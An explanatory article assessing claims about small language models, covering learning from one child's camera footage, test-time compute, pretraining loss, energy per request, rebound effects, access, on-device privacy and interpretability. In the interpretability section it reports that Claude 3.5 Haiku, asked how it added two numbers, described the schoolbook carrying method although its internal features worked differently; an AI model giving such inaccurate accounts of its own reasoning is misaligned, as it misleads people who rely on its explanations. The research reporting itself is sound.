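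In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues, with Lake as senior author, used real speech and far less of it. One child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It recorded 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking life in that period, which yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model learned to represent a frame and an utterance similarly if they had occurred together. Given a word such as "ball", it picked the matching frame out of four 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Accuracy dropped to 26.7 percent when the researchers shuffled the frames and utterances before training, which shows that the model had learned from the pairing. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, scored 66.7 percent.

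Lake told Leffer, for Scientific American, that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalize. The harder half of the study makes this doubtful. Given new pictures of objects on a white background, the child-trained model scored 34.7 percent and CLIP scored 99.4 percent. Leffer wrote that the model identified "many of those objects" but didn't give its score. Mao (2025) calls that score "not very good" in *A simple start to a super skill*, an account for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. The comparison favors CLIP because it had trained on this type of picture, but covering more types of picture is much of the benefit of a large dataset. Portelance also pointed out to Leffer that the study dealt only with nouns for physical objects and left out verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas.

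Both experiments are good evidence about what a network can learn in principle, but weak evidence that a company could build a competitive chatbot from a small dataset.

### Test-time compute

By January 2025, Leffer was reporting on another alternative, in which developers spend extra computation on each answer. They can have a model answer the same question many times, or prompt it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They can also add a verifier, a program that grades answers or individual steps and selects the best. When the answer is computer code, the verifier may simply run it to see whether it works.

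If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem, 16 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 97 percent of the time, but something still has to identify that answer. This is why Amanda Bertsch, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Leffer that the biggest gains had come in code and math, while poems and translations benefit less. Repetition also helps little when a model is very unlikely to solve a problem. With a 0.1 percent chance per attempt, 16 attempts will include a correct answer less than 2 percent of the time.

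OpenAI reported that o1, its first widely available model of this type, was up to eight times as accurate as its predecessors on programming-competition problems. But this approach can also take much more time, energy and money. Ekin Akyürek, a doctoral student at MIT, told Leffer that a method he had helped develop raised the response time from about five seconds to five minutes, with a matching rise in energy use. A single task for o3, the next model, cost an estimated $17 to more than $1,000, depending on the version.

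Developers can shorten the wait by generating answers in parallel. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster this way than with one long chain of reasoning, although the long chain used fewer tokens. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared several test-time scaling methods on eight open models and found that the best one depended on the model, the problem's difficulty and the budget, though the best achievable score kept rising with computation.

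Whether this extra thinking can replace a larger model depends partly on how heavily people use the model. Leffer quotes Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon, who had helped test this trade-off, in favor of test-time compute. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with one that had about 14 times as many parameters on competition math problems. The larger model answered once. The small one could revise its answers or use a verifier to search through possible steps until it had used the same total computation, including training.

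If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can spend this many times its usual computation on each answer:

M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate while in use, divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14 and light use (R = 0.16), the small model gets about 258 times its usual computation per answer. With heavy use (R = 22), it gets only about 16 times, because the computation saved on training is spread over many more answers.

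Snell and colleagues found that the small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or under light use, while the larger model tended to do better on the hardest questions and under heavy use. Their setup favored the small model in some ways. They gave the larger model no extra attempts, and they didn't count the computation used to judge each question's difficulty, which involved sampling 2,048 answers per question. A popular chatbot gets heavy use, and Leffer likewise warns that the costs mount when millions of people query a model.

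### Progress at the frontier

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether the largest training runs were still improving models. OpenAI then published the losses of 13 of its base models, which have been trained on text but haven't gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

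Leffer was writing in the slow period, so her "now" was reasonable. Much of the progress around that time came from something other than more parameters and data. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt problems and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This training also teaches models like o3 to reason at length before answering, so comparing the two scores doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra test-time compute. The scores do show that a model can improve a great deal with almost no improvement in its loss.

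The claim has been a poor forecast, though. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the same OpenAI measurements, which run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the acceleration makes that conclusion hard to dispute. However, OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so a company that trained on more or better code would see a larger improvement there than on ordinary prose.

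It is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from size. More parameters, more text, better text and better training methods all lower the loss, so the loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Patel and Han's results suggest that better data contributed a good deal. But if Davidson is right that many new methods help only in large training runs, a company that took Lake's advice and kept its models small would also miss much of the benefit of those methods.

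## Energy, access, privacy and interpretability

Leffer's case for small models holds even if large ones keep improving, because lower energy use, wider access, better privacy and more understandable workings would all be worth having in a less capable model.

### The energy estimates of 2023

Leffer's comparison of Google's electricity use with Ireland's comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023). De Vries started from an analyst firm's estimate that Google would need 512,821 servers to answer every search with something like ChatGPT. At 6.5 kilowatts each, the servers would use 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, about the same as Ireland's 29.3. Spread over nine billion searches a day, that is 8.9 watt-hours per search, about 30 times the reported figure for an ordinary search.

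De Vries didn't expect this to happen because the servers would cost about $100 billion and Nvidia couldn't make them quickly enough. "It's not going to happen like that," he told Leffer in the October interview for Scientific American. He called a broader scenario, in which every data center moved entirely to AI, "not realistic at all." Leffer's November article keeps the "if" but leaves out his warning.

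His main projection concerned the 1.5 million AI servers that Nvidia might ship in 2027:

1,500,000 × 6.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 85.4 TWh a year

With a newer type of server that draws 10.2 kilowatts, the total is 134 TWh. The calculation overstates the total by assuming that every server runs at full power all year, but understates it by omitting cooling and servers sold in earlier years. De Vries told Leffer that cooling adds about 10 percent at Google and 50 percent at an average data center.

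Leffer's other figure, that ChatGPT uses as much electricity a day as 33,000 US households, comes from Moazeni's interview with UW News (2023). He estimated about 1 gigawatt-hour a day for "hundreds of millions" of queries. At 200 million queries, that is 5 watt-hours each. But a graphic in Leffer's later Science News article lists only 13 million queries a day, which would mean 77 watt-hours each.

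The figure of 13 million daily ChatGPT requests is almost certainly wrong. De Vries cites an estimate of 195 million a day in early 2023, and hauntsaninja's blog post *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* puts the number at over a billion once ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. The low figure may have originally counted visitors, since news reports gave ChatGPT about 13 million a day in January 2023. The mistake matters because the graphic uses the figure to show that Google's searches took more energy in total than ChatGPT. The same article says that a ChatGPT query takes ten times as much energy as a search. At that ratio, a billion queries would use as much energy as ten billion searches, more than the 8.5 billion the article gives for Google.

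### Measured energy per request

Patterson told Leffer that he didn't understand "what the science is behind these" estimates, and that only close cooperation with a company like Google could produce an accurate one. In August 2025, he and his colleagues at Google published their own estimate in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025). They reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data center overhead such as cooling used about 0.02 Wh each.

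Other estimates are close. Epoch AI calculated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), put the median for the largest models at 0.31 Wh and conclude that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high.

Elsworth and colleagues also report, from Google's own data, that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies roughly 8 Wh in May 2024. De Vries's two estimates for a Google search with AI were 6.9 and 8.9 Wh. Patterson was right that outsiders were working from proxies, but these estimates may have been reasonable at the time and then gone out of date very quickly.

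The 0.24 Wh figure also isn't enough to calculate Google's total electricity use. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that answers the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. A small share of very long requests could use most of the electricity without changing this number. The figure excludes training and the energy that users' own devices consume.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction in energy use to improvements in the models, and most of the rest of the reduction to better use of the machines. The model improvements include distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. These findings, from a company that also builds some of the largest models, support Stewart's point that smaller models need less power.

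### Total use and the rebound effect

Energy use per AI request has fallen, but total energy use has risen. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that all data centers together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent in a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025. The IEA projects that all data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity.

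De Vries, who now publishes as Alex de Vries-Gao, estimated that AI hardware would use 46 to 82 TWh in 2025, in a passage quoted by the data site FlowingData. The top of that range is close to the 85.4 TWh he had projected for 2027, although the two estimates don't cover the same set of machines. His total has held up much better than his Irish example, since the IEA now calculates that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text would take less than 4 TWh a year. Google has moved partway toward his scenario. In 2024, Scientific American's *What Do Google’s AI Answers Cost the Environment?* reported that the company had promised AI answers in search to a billion people by the end of that year.

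De Vries attributes rising total energy use to the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox, an idea that dates from 1865. When a process becomes more efficient, it gets cheaper and people use it more, and the extra use can outweigh the saving. Suppose the cost of a request is proportional to the energy it uses, e, and the number of requests is proportional to 1/e^s, where s measures how strongly people respond to a lower cost. Total energy is then proportional to e^(1−s). A tenfold cut in energy per request reduces the total by about two-thirds if s is 0.5, but roughly triples it if s is 1.5.

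Electricity is only a small part of the cost of a request, though. Yang and Armour (2026) estimate in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that matching the output of one high-end workstation card takes $24,000 to $34,000 of hardware at resale prices, but only $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year. A chip that only saved power would therefore hardly change the price. A smaller model also needs less hardware, so it should cause a larger rebound.

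Greater efficiency could also bring more machines into use. De Vries points out that efficient models run on ordinary graphics cards, including those that cryptocurrency miners no longer needed after Ethereum ended mining in 2022. He calculates that moving a fifth of those cards to AI could increase electricity use by up to 16.1 TWh a year.

The IEA's figures are consistent with a strong rebound. It reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If total energy use still rose 50 percent, AI data centers must have done at least 15 times as much work, leaving training aside. But the models also became more useful, so people might have used them far more even without the efficiency gains. The historical evidence is also mixed. De Vries's paper notes that data centers' electricity use may have risen only 6 percent between 2010 and 2018, and Andrew Chien, a computer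 scientist at the University of Chicago, told Leffer that efficiency gains had offset growth for decades until about 2020. De Vries's statement to Leffer that "boosting efficiency is not really saving energy in the end" is too strong, since his paper says only that a rebound can happen.

### Long answers from small models

Stewart's energy argument works best for short replies. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) measured the energy models used to answer a "thank you" and found that it rose steeply with model size and depended less on reply length. AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, likewise lists 6.3 Wh per 1,000 queries for phi-1.5 and 26 Wh for Llama-2-13B, which has ten times as many parameters.

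Reasoning models can reverse this ranking. The figures below are in Wh per 1,000 queries. The gpt-oss figures come from *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025), and the others come from AI Energy Score.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 12 | 547 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 1.8 | 4 | 1,479 |
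| SmolLM3-3B | 3 | 18 | 12,791 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 18 | 9,462 |
| gpt-oss, largest version | 117 (about 5 used per token) | – | 5,313 to 8,504 |

With reasoning on, the 3-billion-parameter model used more energy than OpenAI's gpt-oss at its highest setting. These tests run one request at a time, which wastes much of a chip's capacity, so a busy commercial service would probably use much less energy per request.

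Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ran models under more realistic loads and still found a large gap between chat and reasoning. Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules for an average chat reply and 2,192 joules for an average reasoning problem, 23 times as much, though the answer was only 11 times as long. The rest of the difference arises because a server stores intermediate results for every token of each unfinished answer, so long answers fill its memory and fewer requests can share each pass through the parameters. In this test, the maximum fell from 512 simultaneous requests to 128.

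Yang and Armour measured 86 open models on the same seven benchmarks, with the servers fully loaded. Energy use followed the number of tokens a model wrote much more closely than the number of parameters it used per token. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. This was far less than in the other studies, probably because the models also wrote fairly long answers to these hard questions with reasoning off. The median score gain from reasoning was 4.5 points, and eight of 44 models scored lower with it on. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter model that reasoned used 27 times as much energy as a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that didn't, and scored two points lower.

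A small share of long requests can account for most of a service's electricity use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that total energy use can more than double if 10 percent of requests are long. For example, if each long request takes 13 times the usual energy, the total is 0.9 + 0.1 × 13, or 2.2 times the original.

Running the model on a personal device doesn't necessarily save energy either, because the device usually serves one person at a time and can't share the work across requests. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), the most accurate system combined a small Phi model with ordinary programs that handled some of the problems. It used 0.21 Wh per prompt, nearly as much as Google's median Gemini prompt, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and measurement methods differ. A device can still save energy if its answers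 are short. Limiting the Phi system to 30 tokens instead of 512 cut its energy use by a factor of 6.9, but accuracy fell from 99 to 79.7 percent. Parameter count is also a poor guide to energy use. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model that reasons by default and uses about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models.

### Who can train, modify and run a model

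Portelance's claim that small models "democratize AI" is well supported when it comes to running them. Of the 86 models that Oxford researchers Yang and Armour tested, 31 fit on a single consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Size still limits access to the largest models, since those with more than 400 billion parameters were beyond the researchers' computing budget.

Modifying a model was already becoming easier when Leffer wrote. In *QLoRA* (May 2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte GPU. They stored the original parameters at four bits each (about 33 gigabytes in all), left them unchanged, and trained a much smaller set of added parameters. A university group could therefore adapt a fairly large model even if it could not afford to build one.

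Training a competitive model from scratch is much harder, even a small one. Phi-1.5's 1,500 GPU hours would cost about $3,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Phi-3-mini needed roughly 64 times as much computation, which would cost nearly $200,000 on the same hardware at the same price, not counting staff, data and failed attempts. All eleven model families in Yang and Armour's study come from companies, including Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But AI Energy Score also lists OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, in versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

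Most people outside the large companies can now use and adapt models that those companies trained. This depends at least as much on whether the companies publish the parameters as on the models' size, because outsiders can modify a large open model if they rent a large enough server, but they can't modify a secret model of any size. Portelance's claim is strongest for her own field, where a model of human learning may need only a few million parameters and a researcher can train it from scratch.

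### Privacy on phones and appliances

Stewart's privacy argument depends on the whole model fitting on the device, so that no company can store the owner's words on a server and no one can intercept them on the way there. At four bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 gigabytes, which a modern phone can hold, while a model of GPT-3's size would take almost 90 gigabytes.

Phone makers have partly adopted this idea. In 2024, Apple introduced a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its recent phones and handles tasks such as summarizing notifications and rewriting text. Harder requests go to a larger model on Apple's servers. The company says it designed those servers to delete the data after answering. Google's Gemini Nano summarizes recordings on some Pixel phones, while the main Gemini app relies on data centers.

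Home devices have sometimes moved toward the cloud instead. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers process their voice requests locally, saying that its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. The speakers are close to the kind of household product Stewart had in mind, but Amazon put a more capable assistant ahead of the privacy benefit.

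Local processing makes privacy possible but doesn't guarantee it. Small models recall facts poorly, and although a phone can compensate by fetching text from the internet, the search reveals what the owner is asking about. A refrigerator that makes shopping lists can avoid such searches, but an assistant that answers medical questions may not be able to. The manufacturer can also collect a record of the conversation after the local model has finished.

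Privacy does not always require a small model. A hospital can also keep patient data away from the AI company by running a large open model on its own servers. Small size matters most to people who have only a phone or a laptop.

### Whether small models are easier to understand

Lake's preference for a million parameters over a billion depends on the assumption that understanding a model means knowing what each parameter does. Few researchers now try to explain large models that way. They usually study neurons, which each combine many inputs into one number, or features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a recognizable concept.

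In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, produced particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers' tracing gives the kind of explanation Lake wanted, for a model far larger than he thought practical to study. But they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

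Researchers used features because the standard view held that single neurons were too muddled, each responding to several unrelated concepts. Recent work challenges this view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Even when researchers know each neuron's job, they still have the harder task of working out how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

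Larger models may even be easier to interpret, because a network with few neurons has to fit many concepts into them, which could make each neuron harder to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models in which most parameters were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This made the models easier to understand but less capable, and larger models offered a better trade-off between the two. However, they struggled to keep the models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is some support for Lake.

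Size therefore seems to be a real obstacle to explaining a model completely, but less of an obstacle to explaining a particular answer. This work doesn't affect Lake's other reason for preferring small models, which is to compare them with human learning. For that comparison, he needs to know what a model was trained on as well as how it works. He can check 61 hours of video from one child's camera, but he can't check a large part of the internet.
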